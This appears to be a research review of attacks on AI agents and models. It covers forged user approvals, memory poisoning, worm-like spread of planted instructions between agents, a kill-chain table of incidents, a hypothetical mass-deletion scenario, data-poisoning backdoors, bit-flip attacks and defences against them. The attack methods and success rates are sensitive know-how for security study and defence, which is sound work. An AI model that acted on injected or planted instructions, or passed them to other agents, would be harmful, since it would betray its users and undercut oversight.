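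Dabirsiaghi planted the same false approval in nine harnesses and ran each one's summarising step 15 times, using three models. The summary presented the approval as the user's own in 87% to 100% of trials in the five harnesses that merge the messages, and in none of the trials in the four that keep the records separate. In another test of pi, one of the vulnerable harnesses, the rate was 87% with an imitation label and 6% for the same words without one.

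Agents then acted on the false approval as readily as on a real one. With either kind of approval, an agent ran the attacker's command in five of five trials after a fairly short session and in two of five after a session of about 263,000 tokens. It never ran the command without an approval. These samples are small, and the tests used only parts of each product. In a live test of the complete pi program, the attack worked only about half the time, partly because the summary sometimes included the agent's earlier suspicions of the web page. A command to steal passwords never ran in live testing, even when the summary contained the approval.

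The cause is in ordinary code, so programmers can fix it there by neutralising imitation labels before merging the messages. Dabirsiaghi also tested a program that compares the summary with the user's real messages. It caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly flagged 2% of legitimate content.

### Memory that outlasts the session

A summary normally affects one session, but many assistants also keep a long-term memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which outside text can enter it:

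- The text contains an instruction to remember something.
- The agent has a standing order to save useful information, and the text looks useful.
- The harness summarises a session into memory.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, including any step that a stranger contributed.

They found that agents typically store such entries without checking them or reliably recording their source. Their attacks succeeded about half the time on average across two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes.

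The most informative experiment separates the steps that such an attack needs. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, made 700 pairs, each consisting of an ordinary document and a false fact about the user, such as a preference for a certain way of handling files. They tested whether six assistants stored the false fact, whether a later session retrieved it, and whether the assistant then acted on it. The later session no longer contained the document. For the 200 facts meant to influence an agent's actions, the results were:

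| Model | Stored the false memory | Retrieved it for a related request | Acted on it once retrieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

Claude resisted false entries almost entirely at the point of storage. Once one was in its memory, Claude acted on it in most cases. The assistants had little reason to doubt such entries, which looked like the ordinary preferences that memory is meant to hold.

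The study reports success rates for all three steps together of 3% to 66% on related requests and at most 5% on unrelated ones. Multiplying GPT-5.4's figures in the table would give 79%, so the separate rates seem to overstate how often the complete attack succeeds. The researchers also tried some of their attacks on the public websites of three assistants, and 22 to 24 of 25 attempts planted the memory. This confirms that the weakness exists in real products, but it doesn't measure how common it is, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

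Warnings in the system prompt helped some models much more than others. With the best-tuned warning, Gemini and Claude stored none of the false memories. The same warning cut the rate at which Kimi stored false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs from 95% to 6%, but the rate rose to 65% when the attacker adapted to the warning.

### From one agent to the next

Agents also read each other's messages. OpenClaw, an open-source agent with more than 40,000 active installations, can join group chats and install extensions, called skills, from a public marketplace. Each time it starts, it loads a set of instruction files that it can also edit. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a planted instruction could enter these files and spread to other agents.

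The researchers ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network, 50 for each combination of five models, three delivery routes and three harmful tasks. A trial counted as a success only if the instruction entered the startup file, ran after a restart and then appeared in the agent's messages to others. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. The study included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Malicious skills were the most effective route, succeeding in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages.

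The infecting agent could make up to three attempts, each with several rounds of persuasion. The first attempt succeeded in 22% to 62% of trials, depending on the model.

In 90 further trials, the planted instruction remained in the file after five restarts every time. Chains of infection, tracked for up to five agents, averaged 4.8 steps through skills and 4.1 through web pages. They averaged only 3.0 when each agent itself had to write out the instruction, because the wording became vaguer with every copy.

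Agents that refused the harmful task sometimes still spread the instruction. With Kimi-K2.5, the instruction entered the startup file in 65% of trials. The agent carried it out in 48% of trials and passed it on in 55%. Zhang and colleagues call agents that spread an instruction without carrying it out "asymptomatic carriers". One of the three tasks, fetching new orders from a web page at every start, would give an attacker open-ended control. It succeeded in 57% of trials.

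OpenClaw's optional sandbox stopped every infection in the tests, but Matsuoka notes that it was not enabled in any of the 82 public configurations the study surveyed.

Zhang and colleagues also project that the worm could reach most of 40,000 agents within seven or eight rounds of contact. They assume that every infected agent meets five others per round, which they did not measure, and that the success rates they measured in the laboratory hold everywhere. For the most vulnerable model that rate was 0.84, so each infected agent would infect 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others per round.

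### Which stages have happened outside the laboratory?

Security specialists describe attacks on companies as a kill chain, a series of stages that defenders can interrupt. Brodt and colleagues, who include the security expert Bruce Schneier, adapted the idea to attacks that begin with a prompt, which they call promptware. Counting the entries in their table of 36 incidents and studies gives:

| Stage | What happens | Cases, out of 36 |
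| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets past the model's refusals or the application's restrictions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model reveals what data and tools it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives for later use | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new orders | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, programs or people | 11 |
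| Action on objective | The attacker gets data, money or another result | 36 |

Attacks can skip or combine stages, and no case included more than five. In one demonstration, a calendar invitation led Google's assistant to open the video-call program Zoom and stream video of the user. In another, an e-mail made an assistant copy the hostile text and private data into new messages. Brodt and colleagues point out in a later article that neither demonstration included reconnaissance or command and control.

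The average number of stages rose between 2023 and early 2026, which Brodt and colleagues interpret as attacks maturing. But the 36 cases were selected for prominence, and most appear to be demonstrations by researchers, so the trend may partly reflect what researchers chose to demonstrate. In nine of the 17 cases classed as "persistence", including EchoLeak, the text stayed in a mailbox, document or other store that the application might search again. Only six involved memory or settings that the application loads every time.

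Real attackers have clearly achieved the beginning and the end of the chain. In November 2024, someone talked an AI agent called Freysa into handing over $47,000 in cryptocurrency, although Freysa was a public game that invited people to try. In July 2025, an attacker got destructive instructions for an AI agent into an official release of Amazon's Q coding extension, and only a syntax error stopped them from running. Matsuoka reports that a study of 98,380 public agent skills confirmed 157 as malicious.

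There is less evidence for the middle stages. Pulipaka and colleagues cite a Microsoft report on recommendations planted in assistants' memories, which Dash and colleagues count as a real-world incident. The clearest case of persistence in a coding agent comes from ordinary malware. In May 2026 a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud compromised about 323 software packages and added startup commands to coding agents' settings. It spread by running code, whereas in the AgentWorm tests the models passed on the hostile text. The reviewed real-world incidents include no outbreak in which models spread the text this way.

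### A complete chain on paper

Matsuoka analyses how these stages might combine into a disaster across many organisations. In the scenario, many agents contain the same dormant rule, a later message activates it, and the agents delete everything they can reach, including backups. Matsuoka calls this "Order 66", after the order in *Star Wars* that turns soldiers with hidden implants against their commanders.

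Six conditions must hold together. A harmful rule must be present, survive until needed and become active. The agent must have the authority to act and valuable targets within reach, and recovery must fail. Writing *C* for all six, the disaster requires

*C* and [(*I* and *T*) or (*S* and *T*) or *P*]

Here *I* means that a widely used model or extension already contains the rule, *S* that someone plants the rule in many agents after release, *T* that a trigger reaches many agents, and *P* that the rule spreads from agent to agent.

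Defenders can prevent the disaster by stopping any one of the six conditions, but not by blocking a single route. For example, if they stop the trigger from reaching many agents, the rule can still spread from one agent to another. They would have to block both *T* and *P*, or all of *I*, *S* and *P*.

The links have very different support:

| Link in the scenario | What supports it |
| --- | --- |
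| A dormant rule can exist in weights or memory | Controlled experiments |
| It can survive until a trigger arrives | Controlled experiments |
| Hostile text can spread between agents | Controlled experiments |
| A trusted release can carry hostile instructions | The Amazon Q incident |
| Agents have authority over important data | Possible in some products, but depends on how the owner sets them up |
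| The rule works across different companies' agents | Nobody has measured this |
| Recovery fails on a large scale | An assumption, since offline backups and isolating machines still work |

Evidence for each link would not be evidence that the whole chain occurs. Matsuoka found no public case up to 5 August 2026 in which all the links occurred together, and does not multiply the published success rates because they come from incompatible experiments.

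The numbers in Matsuoka's calculation of how such a rule might spread are invented, as the paper makes clear. The example has two groups of agents, one well connected and one more isolated. Each infected agent in the connected group infects 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in the isolated group. Each one in the isolated group infects 0.45 in its own group and 0.55 in the connected group. Neither group could sustain an outbreak alone, because both 0.75 and 0.45 are below one. But they keep reinfecting each other, and the total grows by about 9% per generation. This happens whenever

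0.40 × 0.55 > (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.45)

The left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.1375. Lowering both cross-infection figures by a quarter would reduce the left side to about 0.124, which is below the right side, so the outbreak would die out. This is why defenders should look at connections between groups of agents, but the example can't show whether real agents would sustain an outbreak.

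## Are these attacks weird machines, or do they only resemble them?

Dullien's definition of a weird machine requires an intended machine to depart from, a weird state, and inputs that work as instructions once the program is in that state. Prompt injection against an agent comes close to meeting these conditions. A flipped weight technically meets them but gives the attacker little to program, and data poisoning barely meets them. Dullien did not discuss neural networks, so the last three columns of this table are an interpretation.

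| | Linked-list server | Flipped weight | Poisoned documents | Injected sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended machine | A store that returns a secret only for its password | The network with the weights its developer released | None that anyone can write down | An agent that acts only for people entitled to instruct it |
| Weird state | A pointer leads to the wrong cell | The weights differ from the released ones | None, because the training program works as designed | The agent treats a stranger's text as the user's, or as trusted data |
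| Instructions | Later messages | Later prompts, which cannot change the weights | The documents, and later the trigger | The injected text |
| Can the attacker go on programming? | Yes | No more than any other user | Only by choosing when to use the trigger | Yes, if the agent keeps reading text the attacker controls |

### Input as a program

Adversarial reprogramming is the oldest evidence that a neural network can run an attacker's program. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) took six classifiers that sort photographs into 1,000 categories and made them count squares. They placed a small picture containing one to ten squares in the middle of a larger image and filled the rest with a coloured pattern. They assigned the first ten categories to the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

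They found the pattern by gradual adjustment, as in training, but changed only the pattern and left the weights alone. Each classifier needed only one pattern, which was reused for every new picture. The classifiers counted correctly 98% to nearly 100% of the time. With other patterns, the classifiers recognised 95% to 98% of handwritten digits and 59% to 69% of small photographs from ten new categories, where guessing would score 10%.

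The pattern works as a program and the small picture as its data. Elsayed and colleagues point out that this requires a nonlinear model. In a linear one, with picture x and pattern θ,

output = v_x · x + v_θ · θ

where v_x and v_θ are the model's weights. The pattern adds the same amount whatever the picture contains, so it can favour one answer but can't change how the model processes the picture. In a deep network, the two interact.

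Accuracy stayed at about 97% when the researchers shuffled the digits' pixels, so the digits didn't need to resemble the classifiers' training images. A later method, described in *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2021), needs only a model's outputs, not its weights. It repurposed photograph classifiers for medical tasks such as detecting melanoma.

Elsayed and colleagues compared their attack to a weird machine, but it is closer to unauthorised use of a working machine than to an exploit. As they noted, the attacker never gains access to the host computer. Unlike in Dullien's case, the program was not a small write. In the counting task it filled more than 98% of the image, although much smaller or fainter patterns also worked with lower accuracy. Nothing was in a weird state, because the weights were intact and the image was a valid input. A classifier of this kind also keeps no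 memory from one image to the next, so the attacker can't build up a computation over several inputs.

A language model does have a kind of memory, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that this can be enough for prompting to be Turing-complete. There is a single transformer (the type of network behind most language models) Γ such that for every computable function φ, some prompt π_φ gives

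Γ(π_φ followed by x) = φ(x)

for every input x on which φ is defined, apart from some simple encoding and decoding. The proof uses a specially constructed transformer that calculates with perfect accuracy and writes out its intermediate steps. It shows what the architecture permits, which may be quite different from what a trained model does.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) tested an existing model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and concluded in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that it can act as a general-purpose computer. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reached the same conclusion for a Llama 4 model in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*. They relied on a Lag system, a very simple computer that works on a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first two symbols, looks up a rule, adds one or two symbols to the end and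 moves forward one symbol. A Lag system with 1,857 rules can imitate any computer program. An automated search found a system prompt that made Llama 4 apply all 1,857 rules correctly. A simple outer procedure stored the growing string and gave the model the next two symbols.

These proofs matter less for security than they might seem to. A lookup table with 1,857 entries would pass the same test. Lewandowski and colleagues also got universal computation from untrained networks with random weights, after training one network to translate symbols into inputs and another to translate outputs back into symbols. Elsayed and colleagues had mostly failed to reprogram untrained classifiers, so the translating networks may account for much of this result. In any case, the capacity for universal computation doesn't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, because a random network can have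 it too.

Nobody broke a security rule in these experiments either, because the researchers wrote the system prompt as a legitimate operator would. This is why Dullien rejects Turing-completeness as a test of exploits. The proofs do support one part of the weird-machine idea, that input can literally be a program. But a language model is programmable before anyone corrupts it, whereas the attacker on Dullien's server has to corrupt memory to create a programmable machine.

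### The parser behind the model

*AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (von Hippel and Miyazono, 2025) bases its argument on the software that receives a model's output. Developers often ask a model for structured output, text in a fixed format that another program can process. Both structured outputs and tool calls have to go through a parser, the code that reads the text and works out its structure. At one company that hosts models, about 21% of requests involved structured outputs and 33% involved tool calls.

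A parser is ordinary software, and it can contain an ordinary weird machine. An attacker who influences the model through prompt injection or data poisoning could make it produce malformed text that exploits a bug in the parser. Von Hippel and Miyazono observe that developers usually build these parsers piece by piece and run them alongside the main application without isolation. They surveyed five start-up founders, four of whom used structured outputs or special-purpose languages, though they call the small sample anecdotal.

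The theory applies directly here. The parser has a format to enforce, so we can say which of its states are weird, and the model only delivers the hostile input. The LangSec remedy also applies, so an agent's database tool should accept only a small part of SQL. *CBCL* (2026) extends the idea to messages between agents, with a language designed to stay simple enough to check even as agents add to it.

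The claim in von Hippel and Miyazono's title is still too broad. Many injected instructions lead to a well-formed tool call, such as an e-mail to the wrong person, which even a flawless parser would accept. Von Hippel and Miyazono also propose policies on what a tool may do, such as never deleting data, but such policies go beyond recognising valid input.

### A flipped weight leaves little to program

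A model with a flipped weight fits Dullien's definition of a weird machine if the intended machine is the network with its released weights. The flip puts the computer in a state that the intended machine never has, and the normal operations then run on that state. The result is formally a weird machine, but a very limited one.

In the linked-list server, each message can change the memory that the next one uses. The attacker uses one wrong pointer to overwrite a password, then uses the overwritten password to steal a secret. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it runs, so an attacker can use prompts to select among the altered network's outputs, but not to turn one wrong weight into a second. This probably explains why the published flips produce effects fixed in advance, such as a wrong answer or missing refusals.

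*PrisonBreak* is only an apparent exception. Users can make any request after the flips, but the model could already follow open-ended requests, and the flips just stopped it from refusing some of them. This is closer to changing a permission setting on a machine that was already programmable.

Dullien's theory is a poor guide to how much damage a flip does. Like the flat array, a table of weights has no pointers, but no ordinary prompt can change a weight. The proof that ordinary messages could imitate a flip therefore doesn't carry over, and one flip can ruin the model. The theory also couldn't have identified super weights, which researchers found by experiment.

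Bit flips in a graphics card's page tables are different because the attacker's program can keep changing memory after the first flip. This makes GPUBreach and similar attacks weird machines in the full sense, but the machine is in the computer's memory management and would work the same way if the card were not running a neural network.

### Poisoned training has no clear weird state

A training program processes poisoned documents exactly as its developer designed it to, and never enters a state that the rules of training forbid.

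Defining the intended machine instead as the model that honest data would have produced does not identify a single model, because there are many possible honest datasets and the same data can produce different models depending on the random seed. Nobody can specify which of these models is the intended one, or say exactly how far a poisoned model departs from it.

The poisoned documents loosely resemble a program that training turns into behaviour. The attacker writes them once, before the model exists, and can't revise them after seeing the result. A backdoor then works like an undocumented command. The nearest equivalent in ordinary software is probably malicious code that someone slips into a library before a developer builds a product with it, which is a serious attack but doesn't need a weird machine.

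LangSec's advice to check each input fully before acting on it also helps less here. Clarke and colleagues studied poisoned examples that had little or no effect until mixed with clean ones. Whether such an example is harmful depends on the rest of the collection, so a recogniser can't determine this by examining one document at a time.

### An injected sentence and a missing specification

Language models are built to follow instructions, so a model that follows an injected sentence is working normally on the wrong person's text. Dullien's definitions require a specification of the correct behaviour. Nobody has a complete one for a chatbot that must respond sensibly to any text, so there is no general way to sort its internal states into sane and weird ones.

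An agent is easier to specify than the model inside it. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, start from the fact that the same action can be legitimate or a violation, depending on whose instruction led to it. They propose four security properties:

- The agent pursues only authorised objectives.
- Each action serves those objectives.
- The agent carries out commands only from authenticated sources.
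- Information flows respect the boundaries between levels of privilege.

With properties like these, an injected e-mail that triggers a payment is a violation even if every component works normally. The agent then resembles a website under SQL injection, where the database correctly runs a query that the site should never have sent. The harness can be specified even more exactly. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the harness's rules for information flow have a computer-checked proof, but the model it calls does not.

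There may also be a weird state inside the model. Harnesses mark each part of the context with a role, such as user or tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, to detect the effect of these markers. They put the same neutral passages under every marker so that the probe could not learn from the wording.

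Removing all the markers from a conversation barely changed the probe's readings. With the whole conversation under the user's marker, passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning. Style therefore affected the readings more than the marker, which was supposed to identify the source of the text. In a test with 212 variants of an injected command, the model was more likely to obey when the command registered more strongly as the user's.

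The harness records the true role of every passage, so on this point the model's internal state can be checked against a correct answer. On this interpretation, the best candidate for a weird state in a language model is one in which a stranger's text registers as the user's. The match is imperfect because the probe gives a continuous reading, while Dullien's computer is either in a weird state or not. The confusion can also arise without an attacker. Ye and colleagues cite cases in which Claude produced text that sounded like a user's command and later acted on it as if the user had sent it.

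### Why a better filter cannot be a recogniser

The same English words can be a legitimate command or an attack, depending on who wrote them. A recogniser that receives only the words therefore can't tell the two apart, and making it powerful enough to handle a higher level of the Chomsky hierarchy wouldn't help.

Undecidability separately limits filters on a model's output. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a guard that blocks or passes each output of a model that can produce any finite string. They prove that a guard that never makes a mistake exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which strings the policy forbids. Such an algorithm could serve as the guard. Conversely, a perfect guard gives the right verdict on every string, so it is such an algorithm.

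In general, no algorithm can decide whether a text complies with a policy about what a program will do when it runs. Every guard therefore makes the wrong decision on infinitely many strings. Amer and colleagues stress that this doesn't show how often a guard fails in practice. Real outputs also have a maximum length, so a finite list of forbidden texts would in principle decide any fixed policy about them, though nobody could write the list.

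Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, make a stronger claim, that a model can't prevent prompt injection perfectly if it processes instructions and data through the same internal representations. Part of their argument is a standard formula. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart from a representation is

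error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV measures how different the two sets of representations are, from 0 if they are distributed identically to 1 if they never overlap, which is the only case in which the error can be zero. For the representations that matter most, deep inside the model, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap and support the assumption with measurements on one Llama model.

The rest of the proof establishes less than they claim. It shows that training a model to behave correctly on a finite set of examples doesn't by itself guarantee correct behaviour on every other input. That result is important, but it doesn't show that the model must fail on some input, because a model can generalise correctly from examples. In their own small test, both models refused the harmful request in all five injections.

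Pant and colleagues also match the parts of a language model with those of a computer under a buffer overflow, and say that this comparison explains the result but isn't part of the proof. They match shared memory with shared representations, which seems fair. Matching attention with the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, is less convincing. A program counter points to one instruction at a time and should never point to untrusted data. Attention has no single jump at which control passes to the attacker, because it draws on the whole context, including untrusted text that an assistant has to read to summarise a web page.

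Prompt injection still fits the theory better than the other two corruptions, because the attacker can sometimes keep giving the agent new instructions. This happens when the agent repeatedly fetches text from the attacker, as in the ChatGPT demonstration that gave the attacker open-ended control. The attacker writes the instructions in plain English and doesn't have to work out an awkward instruction set first, so the attack is more like the 1996 overflow that ran the attacker's own code than like the one-bit theft from the linked list.

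### Where the theory makes predictions

LangSec has made some predictions about AI systems, which makes it more useful than a theory that only renames known attacks. In the clearest case, Von Hippel and Miyazono expected attackers to target the parsers behind language models. A later paper, *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (November 2026), is devoted to "tool-call smuggling", an attack on those parsers in agents.

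Dullien also predicted that attackers would get around defences that block only one technique. The 12 broken defences that Nasr and colleagues studied fit this prediction, as do the repeated failures of n8n's blocklist. These cases are weaker support for the theory, because anyone who expects attackers to adapt would have predicted the same.

The theory also implies that separating commands from data should help, as it did in the telephone network. Telephone companies stopped callers from imitating control tones by moving commands to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s (Schneier on Security, *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, 2024). But unlike a telephone switch, an agent has to understand the content it handles and often choose its next action based on it, so a separate command channel can't remove all of a web page's influence.

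Exact checks are more promising for actions than for text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor which sees every action before it happens can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions. This fits LangSec's preference for simple languages, because a list of permitted tool calls is far simpler than English. But the monitor can't ensure that a permitted action serves the right person, so the harness also has to track where each instruction came from. The theory of trust laundering implies the same need, because the source of a text tends to get lost between components.

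Weird machine theory offers terms for describing most of this field's quantitative findings but doesn't predict them. For example, it doesn't imply that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, that a model has a handful of super weights, or that false data succeeds against an agent more often than a familiar injected command. Dullien's definitions also give each state and input exactly one next state, whereas a language model usually chooses its tokens partly at random. The same injected sentence can therefore work on one run and fail on the next, and only experiments can measure how often it works.

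## Which ways of building and training a model limit the damage?

Corrupted weights and poisoned training examples need different defences. An operator can compare a model's weights with a clean copy and restore any that have changed. This doesn't help against poisoned data, because the clean copy already contains the planted behaviour. For each kind of corruption, a few defences come with a proof, while the rest have only done well in tests.

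### Checking the weights

A cryptographic hash condenses a file into a short code that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. *BridgeHammer* (2026), which plants a backdoor by flipping bits in memory that a processor shares with its built-in graphics unit, also tests hashing as a defence. Just before the model runs, the program hashes the weights, compares the result with a stored code, and stops if the two differ. Nobody knows a practical way to produce two files with the same code, so the check should catch any change made before it runs. The check takes time in proportion to the size of the model, and *BridgeHammer* runs it only once, when the operator deploys the model, so it would miss any bit that flips afterwards.

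*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by checking the weights whenever the chip reads them from memory. It stores the check bits in the lowest bits of the weights, where small changes do little harm, and the chip releases a result only after all the data behind it has passed the check. The chip locks the key after 64 attempts. If the chip itself is secure and its cipher behaves ideally, an attacker who uses all 64 has about a 1 in 2^122 chance of getting an altered weight into a released result. In a hardware simulation with a model of half a billion weights, the checks added 0.41% to the running time. Changing the low bits raised perplexity by less than 0.4% on average. The method needs new circuitry, and an attacker who can flip bits can still take the service down.

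Checks on weights also don't cover the attention data that a service stores to avoid processing the same text twice. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each block of this data when the system stores it and again at every reuse. If the hashes differ, the system discards the block and recalculates it.

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks the model's calculations instead of its stored bits. It runs a fixed input through the model and compares the numbers in the last layer with a record from the intact model. With a 200-token input, this detected 91% to 99.8% of random single-bit flips, depending on the model, and added 1% to 7.7% to the running time. The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits of a weight and had no meaningful effect on perplexity.

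LM-Fix also detected every set of *PrisonBreak* flips tested on one model, but those flips weren't chosen to evade it. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) warn in *BitFlipScope* that an attacker could exploit the fixed input, which may not exercise every part of the model. Neither paper tests such an attack. A hash doesn't have this weakness, because every bit affects the code.

### Finding and repairing the fault

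Reloading a clean copy of the model repairs any number of bit flips, but it can be slow for a large model. LM-Fix stores extra data, equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory, and can use it to recalculate up to 50 damaged weights per layer. This repair was more than 100 times faster than reloading.

Karamat and colleagues first try to locate the damage. If they have a clean copy of the model, they run it and the damaged model on the same text and look for the first block where the internal numbers differ. They then hash the tables in that part of the model and compare individual weights only where the hashes disagree. This cuts the number of comparisons from about 1.9 billion to 17 million. Putting back the clean table restored full accuracy in every case they tested.

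They can also find a damaged block without a clean copy, by multiplying the output that each block adds to the running total by a factor α:

new total = old total + α × block's output

Changing α slightly in a healthy block has little effect on the loss. In a damaged block, the loss rises sharply when α is above 1 and falls when α is below 1. Once the damaged block is found, its α is set to zero, which removes the block's contribution.

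| Model | Accuracy before the flip | After the flip | After removing the block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 61% | 3.2% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 69% | 3.9% | 56% |

This is a good result for a repair without a reference, but it comes from a few single flips that had nearly destroyed the model. The method searches for a block that raises the loss, so it could easily miss flips that steer a model. The *PrisonBreak* flips, for example, lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points on average.

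### Keeping numbers within a range

Other defences limit how far a flipped bit can move a number. *Global Clipper* (2024) does this for activations in transformers that detect objects in images. It records the normal range of values on part of the training data, then cuts off anything outside that range when the model runs.

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to memory. A GPU has too few check bits to repair many flips exactly, so RangeGuard uses them to protect a short label that records roughly how large each number is. When flips push a number into a different range, the memory replaces it with a typical value from the correct range. It ignores changes that keep the number in its range. One version can handle 64 flipped bits in a 32-byte block if they all fall within two 32-bit pieces. Within that limit, no number can be wrong by more than the width of its range.

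The evidence for the effect on the whole model is only empirical. When Ko and colleagues injected random faults into an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to fall at one wrong bit in ten billion, or about 13 bits across all the weights. With RangeGuard, accuracy stayed near normal up to one wrong bit in ten million. The estimated slowdown, again in simulation, was 0.008%.

RangeGuard wasn't tested against a deliberate attack, and limiting the range may not stop one. *SBFA* ruined models with bit flips that kept each changed weight within its layer's normal range, so a check on that range would have accepted them. RangeGuard's ranges are narrower, which should make such flips harder to find, but nobody has reported looking for them.

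### Spreading out the extreme activations

A flipped weight does the most harm when it multiplies one of the model's few extreme activations. Rotated Robustness, the defence that Liu and Chen proposed in March 2026, spreads those activations over many positions. It relies on a matrix Q that rotates a list of numbers without changing its overall length, so that QQᵀ is the identity matrix. For activations X and weights W,

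XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The rotated activations and rotated weights therefore give the same answer as the originals, apart from rounding. The simplest step mixes two activations:

(a, 0) → (a/√2, a/√2)

In total, *d* rounds of mixing spread a single activation of size *a* over 2^d positions, each with size a/2^(d/2). In a layer with 4,096 inputs, twelve rounds would turn one activation of 64 into 4,096 activations of size 1, so a flipped weight would multiply 1 instead of 64. Liu and Chen rotate the weights once, in advance, and mix the most extreme activations most thoroughly.

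The mathematics guarantees this spreading for each activation separately. That doesn't limit the error in the model's output, partly because the spread-out pieces of different activations can add up in the same position.

Liu and Chen repeated their random-flip trials on protected versions of the four larger models, and none failed. Qwen2.5-7B clearly improved, since it had failed in 3.4% of trials without protection. The other three had rarely failed without protection, so the trials give little evidence that it helped them.

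The tests against deliberate attacks are more informative, because Liu and Chen ran a new search for harmful bits against each protected model. They also calculated how many bit flips an attacker who knew the defence would need to reproduce each of three known one-bit faults.

| Defence | Flips before perplexity passed 100, eight models | Flips to reproduce a known fault | Added time per generated token |
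| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 to 18 | 1 | None |
| FaR, which rewires important connections | At most 46 | 1 to 6 | 51% to 221% |
| RADAR, which uses short checksums | At most 100 | 2 | Up to 131% |
| QuaRot, a general-purpose rotation | 40 to more than 100 | 2,714 to 12,341 | 4% to 15% |
| Rotated Robustness | 79 to more than 100 | 1,906 to 12,197 | 0.5% to 10% |

Liu and Chen timed their own GPU versions of FaR and RADAR, so the original designs may run faster on other hardware. Rotated Robustness also increased prompt processing time by 5% to 14%.

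Two flips were enough to evade RADAR because the second cancels the first one's effect on the short checksum. RADAR also failed in every trial with random flips. When it detects an error, it suppresses the whole group of 512 weights. At the error rate in these trials, about 70% of groups would contain a flip, so the repair did far more harm than the flips.

Recreating one particular fault takes the thousands of flips shown in the table. A smaller set of different flips might do as much damage, and Liu and Chen say they haven't established a minimum. QuaRot does almost as well on the larger models even though its designers only wanted to compress models, so most of the benefit seems to come from rotation in general.

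The defence also covers only the 8-bit weights in the model's main tables, not the scales that convert integers back to ordinary numbers, the normalisation weights or the table that turns tokens into numbers. In every 8-bit model, *SBFA* needed only one flip when it could also change the small tables left in floating point. Liu and Chen measured perplexity and accuracy, so it remains unknown whether rotation makes it harder to remove a model's refusals or plant a backdoor.

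### Proofs for small networks

For a small enough network, a program can prove that no permitted flip changes the answer. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 4-bit weights. A weight stored as −1 can become 7, −5, −3 or −2 after one flip. For one input, the network's first output is 0 and its second is the weight divided by 7. The first output is larger unless the weight becomes 7, so only that flip changes the answer.

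Because testing every flip separately is slow, Zhang and colleagues replace a weight with the interval of values it could take and calculate the range of possible outputs. If the correct answer scores highest throughout that range, the network is proven safe against all those flips. If the range is too wide to decide, they use a standard solver on an exact optimisation version of the problem. The method never certifies an unsafe network as safe, and with enough time it can decide every case.

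The tested networks recognised handwritten digits or helped aircraft avoid collisions. They had 4- to 8-bit weights and between 30 and 5,120 hidden neurons. Most were verified as safe with up to four bits flipped, but all were far smaller than a language model.

Each proof also covers only a stated set of inputs, such as slight variations of one image. A verifier that could handle today's language models wouldn't make them safe, because many of them contain fatal bits and would correctly fail verification. It could still help show which weights need the most protection.

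### Does redundancy help by itself?

A single flip can ruin a model, even one with billions of weights. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, found that ordinary training can make the problem worse. When they disrupted the calculations of normally trained models at a high enough rate, those trained on more text sometimes performed worse.

McCourt and colleagues then trained thousands of models with the faults present from the start. In every calculation, random blocks of four numbers dropped out with probability *p*. They compared each model of *N* weights with a fault-free model of η weights that performed equally well, so η/*N* is the share of the model that remains useful. This share fell at first as models grew, but rose again beyond a certain size. It should have kept falling if the models had only learned to keep spare copies of everything. The team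 suspects that the models learn something like an efficient error-correcting code.

This resilience requires extra training text, and more of it at higher fault rates. The experiments stopped at about one billion weights, and it is a conjecture that the trend continues indefinitely. The faults were also much milder than an attack. McCourt and colleagues assumed that errors occur at different random places each time, and that the chip detects them and drops the affected numbers. They did not test an attacker's flip, which stays in one chosen place and can make a weight enormous.

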